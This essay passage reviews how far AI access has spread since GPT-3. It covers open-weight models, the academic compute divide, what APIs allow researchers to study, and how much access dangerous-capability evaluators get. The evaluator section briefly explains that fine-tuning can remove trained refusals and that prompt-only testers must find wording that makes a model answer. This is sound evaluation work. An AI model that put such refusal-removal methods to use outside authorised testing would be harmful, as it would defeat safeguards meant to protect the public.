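### Models that nobody can switch off

Riedl had not allowed for downloadable rivals to GPT-3, which began to appear in 2022 with two models of about its size. In May, Meta released its smaller OPT models and gave the largest, with 175 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for it. BLOOM followed in July, and anyone could download it. Both large models were as hard to run as GPT-3 would have been.

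LLaMA, the Meta model that leaked in 2023, changed this. According to Meta's paper, the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although it was less than a tenth of the size and could run on one GPU. Riedl had supposed that better AI meant larger models, but this smaller model, trained on more text, did better. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 under a license that allowed most companies to build products on it. Less than three years after Riedl's essay, people could keep their own copy of a model better than GPT-3.

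Chinese companies then took the lead in open-weight models. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone use, change and sell it. Seven months later OpenAI released open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest closed models.

How much hardware someone needs depends on how good a model they want to run. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, close to the 700 that Li calculated for GPT-3. Five of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, with 141 gigabytes each, can just hold it, but that is still more than a hobbyist can afford. However, any cloud company is allowed to run the model and sell access, so a customer whom one host turns away can go to another, which GPT-3's customers could not do.

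People can run smaller open models on their own computers, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best ones that fit on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks. A November 2026 headline on the programmer Simon Willison's blog describes running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model, on a laptop (Willison 2026). Its 27 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Benchmarks probably overstate how good small models are, especially at long or unusual tasks. Even so, people can now run a model far better than GPT-3 on a laptop, where nobody else can turn it off.

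This is the strongest evidence against Riedl's forecast, and it weakens Shevlane's case too. The US government can stop an American company from serving Fable, but it would struggle to stop people from running Qwen. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, a government has to look for other points at which to intervene. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

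Relying on freely released models has two weaknesses. A lag of a few months is long when models improve this quickly, and for some work, such as finding security flaws before an attacker does, a second-best model may be no use. The supply also depends on companies that can afford to train large models and choose to give them away. If they stopped, people would keep the models they had, but those would fall further behind.

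### Microsoft's license and customers' ideas

The deal that prompted the September version of Riedl's essay is no longer exclusive. Under the October 2025 terms that Lockwood summarizes, Microsoft's Azure cloud kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's API until 2032 or the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that its license to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would be non-exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps a 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Customers can now choose which cloud provider they use to access OpenAI's models, but they still do not get the weights.

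Riedl's fear that OpenAI would watch what its customers built and copy the best ideas is harder to check. Providers do compete with their customers. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely, it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that makes documents, spreadsheets and presentations, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Many startups sell tools for the same jobs. But OpenAI could have thought of such a product without looking at anyone's prompts, since office work is an obvious market and successful products are public.

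Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. To prove copying, someone would need to show that a provider's product team had used such private records, and the provider would hold that evidence.

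## Who can reproduce and study the strongest models

Riedl thought universities could no longer compete on model size, few outsiders could afford to replicate a result like GPT-3, and firms might one day stop publishing. Cheap access and downloadable models have not resolved these concerns. A developer can build a good product without knowing how the model works or was made, but a scientist often needs to know both.

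### Universities and the compute divide

Less than a month after Riedl's essay appeared, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) reported in *The De-democratization of AI* that much of academia had been falling behind for years. They quoted Riedl's definition of democratization and coined the term "compute divide" for the gap in computing power between large firms and non-elite universities.

Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and GPUs soon became standard equipment for AI research. Few people had expected this change, so Ahmed and Wahed could treat it as something like a natural experiment. They used conferences in other areas of computer science, which the change had hardly affected, to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without it.

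Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. Riedl wrote about universities in general, but the richest ones gained almost as much as the large firms, often by working with those firms.

This is fairly good evidence that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, caused the split, but weaker evidence that computing power was the reason. In the same years, firms hired professors away from universities and built large private datasets, and either could have hurt a mid-ranked university. Ahmed and Wahed also compared the papers' vocabulary and found that large technology firms wrote more about deep learning than universities did. That fits their explanation, but a paper's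 vocabulary is a poor measure of how much computing power its researchers had.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues looked at who had trained 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computing power for their time, the share from academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. They also examined about 1.2 million publications in 25 subfields of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. A 10% rise in the use of terms such as "GPU" in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modeling, the fall was 2.76%.

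That second result is only a correlation. Firms may have moved into language modeling because they expected to make money from it, and brought their computing power with them. Papers that professors write with Google also drop out of the academic-only count, so part of the fall reflects partnerships rather than exclusion.

Both studies are now dated, and the gap in training has widened since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them on its own, and academia produced one. Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive, but no plausible change in the selection would close a gap that large. Riedl was right that universities could not compete in building the largest models.

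Most academic AI researchers have access to very little hardware. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Academics still do most of the published research on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 6,500 papers on these models from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 4,851 had a senior author in academia and 1,425 had one in industry. Only 13% of the papers dealt with the initial training of a model. Most of the rest studied how to adapt or use an existing model, which is close to what Riedl had suggested academics could still do.

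The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but that figure is uncertain because only about one in six papers gave a number. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' survey answers and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their papers reported. Institutions with more computing power also tended to produce more highly cited papers, though famous laboratories attract both equipment and citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, reaches the more reassuring conclusion stated in its title.

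### Catching up with a moving target

A rich university could now train a model the size of GPT-3. Harvard's Kempner Institute has about 1,100 GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Li estimated that training GPT-3 would take one V100 chip 355 years, so 1,100 V100s would need about four months. Newer chips would need much less time.

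Frontier developers no longer train GPT-3. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, a university would have to expand its cluster about fivefold every year to keep pace, and the $25 million that Harvard is considering would gain it five months.

Ahmed and Wahed suggested that governments pay for a "national research cloud", and several governments have since started similar projects. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced an operations center for its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which will coordinate access to computing power, data and models, as Klosowski (2026) notes in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*. A month later Riedl's university, Georgia Tech, opened Nexus, a supercomputer built with the foundation's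 support. Researchers across the United States will be able to use it, according to Georgia Tech (2026).

Britain put £250 million into the first stage of a similar program, which paid for supercomputers at Cambridge and Bristol. In 2025 the government promised to make the program twenty times larger by 2030 (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). But at the five-month doubling rate, the computing power behind notable models grows twentyfold in less than two years. Many research groups also have to share a national machine, while a company can give most of a cluster to one model.

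These programs can still help a lot if someone has four GPUs and wants forty. But they may not meet even that demand. *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that academics are turning to the private sector for computing.

### What an API allows

Researchers can study a model they could not have trained themselves, if its owner lets them. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI counted, developers released 45 through an API, more than by any other method, so it matters a lot how much research an API allows.

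Shevlane examined this question for GPT-3 in his thesis and found that outsiders had learned a lot. Stephanie Lin and colleagues used the API to measure how truthfully the model answered questions, and Abubakar Abid and colleagues used it to show a bias against Muslims. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on high school mathematics. They showed the model eight problems with correct answers before each new problem, then graded the short final answer it wrote. An API is enough for a study like this because it only tests what the model can do.

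Outsiders also found abilities that OpenAI had missed. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that users had written better prompts and got GPT-3 to produce much better code than the company's researchers had.

Shevlane thought the API was a better research tool than its critics claimed, but he described five limits:

- OpenAI set quotas. One researcher told him of a student who had to ration her experiments on the largest model until her monthly allowance reset.
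- Nobody outside could inspect the weights or the activations, which are the values that a model's artificial neurons take as it processes a text.
- Researchers could fine-tune GPT-3 but not change it in other ways. They could not, for example, alter the weights of a single neuron to test what it does.
- OpenAI did not release the training data, so it was often impossible to tell whether GPT-3 had worked something out or had seen the answer on the internet.
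- The API offered only finished models, and no versions saved during training.

Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, described a study that the second limit rules out, because it can't be done with access only to GPT-3's outputs. He and his colleagues took the activations from each layer of a GPT-style model and trained a small program to recognize properties of the text, such as rudeness, from them. The program did better with deeper layers until the last one, where its performance collapsed. The model seemed to discard much of the information it had computed about the text just before predicting the next word.

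An OpenAI researcher argued that people studying the insides of models did not need the largest ones, because so much remained unknown about small models. That was reasonable in 2021, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether a finding from a small model holds in a large one. That question matters most if larger models have new abilities.

None of the five limits is inherent to an API. Shevlane suggested that OpenAI could let researchers search the training data without downloading it, or could offer dozens of versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. He also pointed out that quotas made it harder to misuse the model on a large scale or to copy it by training another model on its outputs.

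An API can support some research that open weights cannot, because its owner can see how people use the model. In 2022 Shevlane complained that OpenAI had not published an analysis of these uses. Social scientists could test whether GPT-3 could write convincing propaganda, but they did not know how much of its actual use was for propaganda, customer service or searching documents.

OpenAI created a further problem, which Shevlane did not list, when it switched off the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. Researchers who had relied on the API could no longer rerun their own experiments. Other academics can still read the papers, with their prompts and settings, but they cannot repeat even inexpensive tests on the same model, let alone reproduce its training.

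### What open weights add

Researchers who download a model avoid most of these limits. They can look at its activations, change its neurons and keep the same version for as long as they like. This is probably one reason why Meta's Llama models were the most used in the papers Hao and colleagues reviewed, ahead of OpenAI's GPT models.

A free model can still be expensive to study. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimate in *Beyond Release* (2025) that the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 GPUs even when each parameter is stored in a single byte. Those GPUs cost about $200,000, not including servers, and a typical academic has half as many. Fine-tuning the whole model takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 H100s, which would cost around $1 million. Researchers can spend less by renting hardware or adjusting only a small part of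 the model, but many choose a smaller model instead.

Researchers also can't learn much from weights alone about how a model came to be as it is. For that, they need the training data and code, which most developers keep private even when they release the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Riedl's one example of a near-replication, publishes both for its Olmo models. One of these, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI. A well-funded non-profit can therefore still make a strong model that outsiders can study from start to finish, though what they learn from Olmo may not apply to the largest closed models.

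### What outside evaluators get

Companies give a few outside organizations special access to a new model, usually to test whether it has dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that these evaluators often did not see much more than an ordinary customer.

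Evaluators mostly get "black-box" access, meaning they can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. They generally cannot examine the model's weights or activations. They also cannot count on "grey-box" access, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word or fine-tuning it on their own data.

A model may fail to explain how to carry out an attack because it lacks the capability or because its developer trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning can help evaluators tell which by removing the trained refusals. With prompts alone, an evaluator has to find wording that gets the model to answer, and can wrongly conclude that the model is safe because nobody found it.

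Evaluators are also short of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says most evaluations should get at least 20 business days, but the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

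The information companies give evaluators also varies. OpenAI assured METR, another evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance helped a little, but METR would have learned more from seeing the results.

Companies have some good reasons to be careful. Evaluators who see a model's probabilities can work out parts of its design, and a version without safeguards would be dangerous if someone misused it. Charnock and colleagues think companies could deal with most of these risks. For instance, companies could let evaluators see a model's activations through an API while keeping the weights on their own computers. Shevlane had wanted this kind of deeper access in 2022.

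The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability would require grey-box access and more information. For the most important decisions, evaluators could examine and modify the model's internals and would know in detail how the company had trained and tested it. The code does not oblige companies to adopt this interpretation.

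Arrangements designed to find dangers are less likely to help academics with other questions, such as how a model represents grammar. OpenAI and Anthropic do run access programs for researchers, and *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, cites several of them. Programs like these can make experiments cheaper, but paying less for prompts does not give researchers access to a model's activations.

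### What companies publish

Companies still publish research. Google and Microsoft each produced more of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied than any university did. Besiroglu and colleagues list several incentives for companies to publish, although Riedl had thought there were none. They say publishing helps a company recruit researchers, impress investors and stop a competitor from patenting the same idea.

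The leading firms have stopped publishing how they make their best models. OpenAI disclosed the model's size, the computing power and the make-up of the training data in the GPT-3 paper, but withheld them from its March 2023 report on GPT-4. Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

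The same is true of training code. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as with none. In 2025, developers withheld it for 80 of the 95 models and made it open source for only four. Riedl's forecast was therefore too broad, but he was right about the part that matters most for replication. Even a group with enough money to copy a leading closed model would have far less information to work from today than it would have had with GPT-3.

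Secrecy at companies and omissions in academic papers both make replication harder. The papers that left out the number of GPUs came mostly from academics, who had less to lose than companies by reporting it.

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics shows how much a company can publish without releasing its model. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, so the missing model is a fairly small loss for them.

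Lack of access to the model is a much larger loss for people who study AI. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Outsiders cannot run those prompts again to see how often the model succeeds or what goes wrong when it fails. In 2020, the researchers whom OpenAI admitted to its API could at least run such tests on GPT-3.
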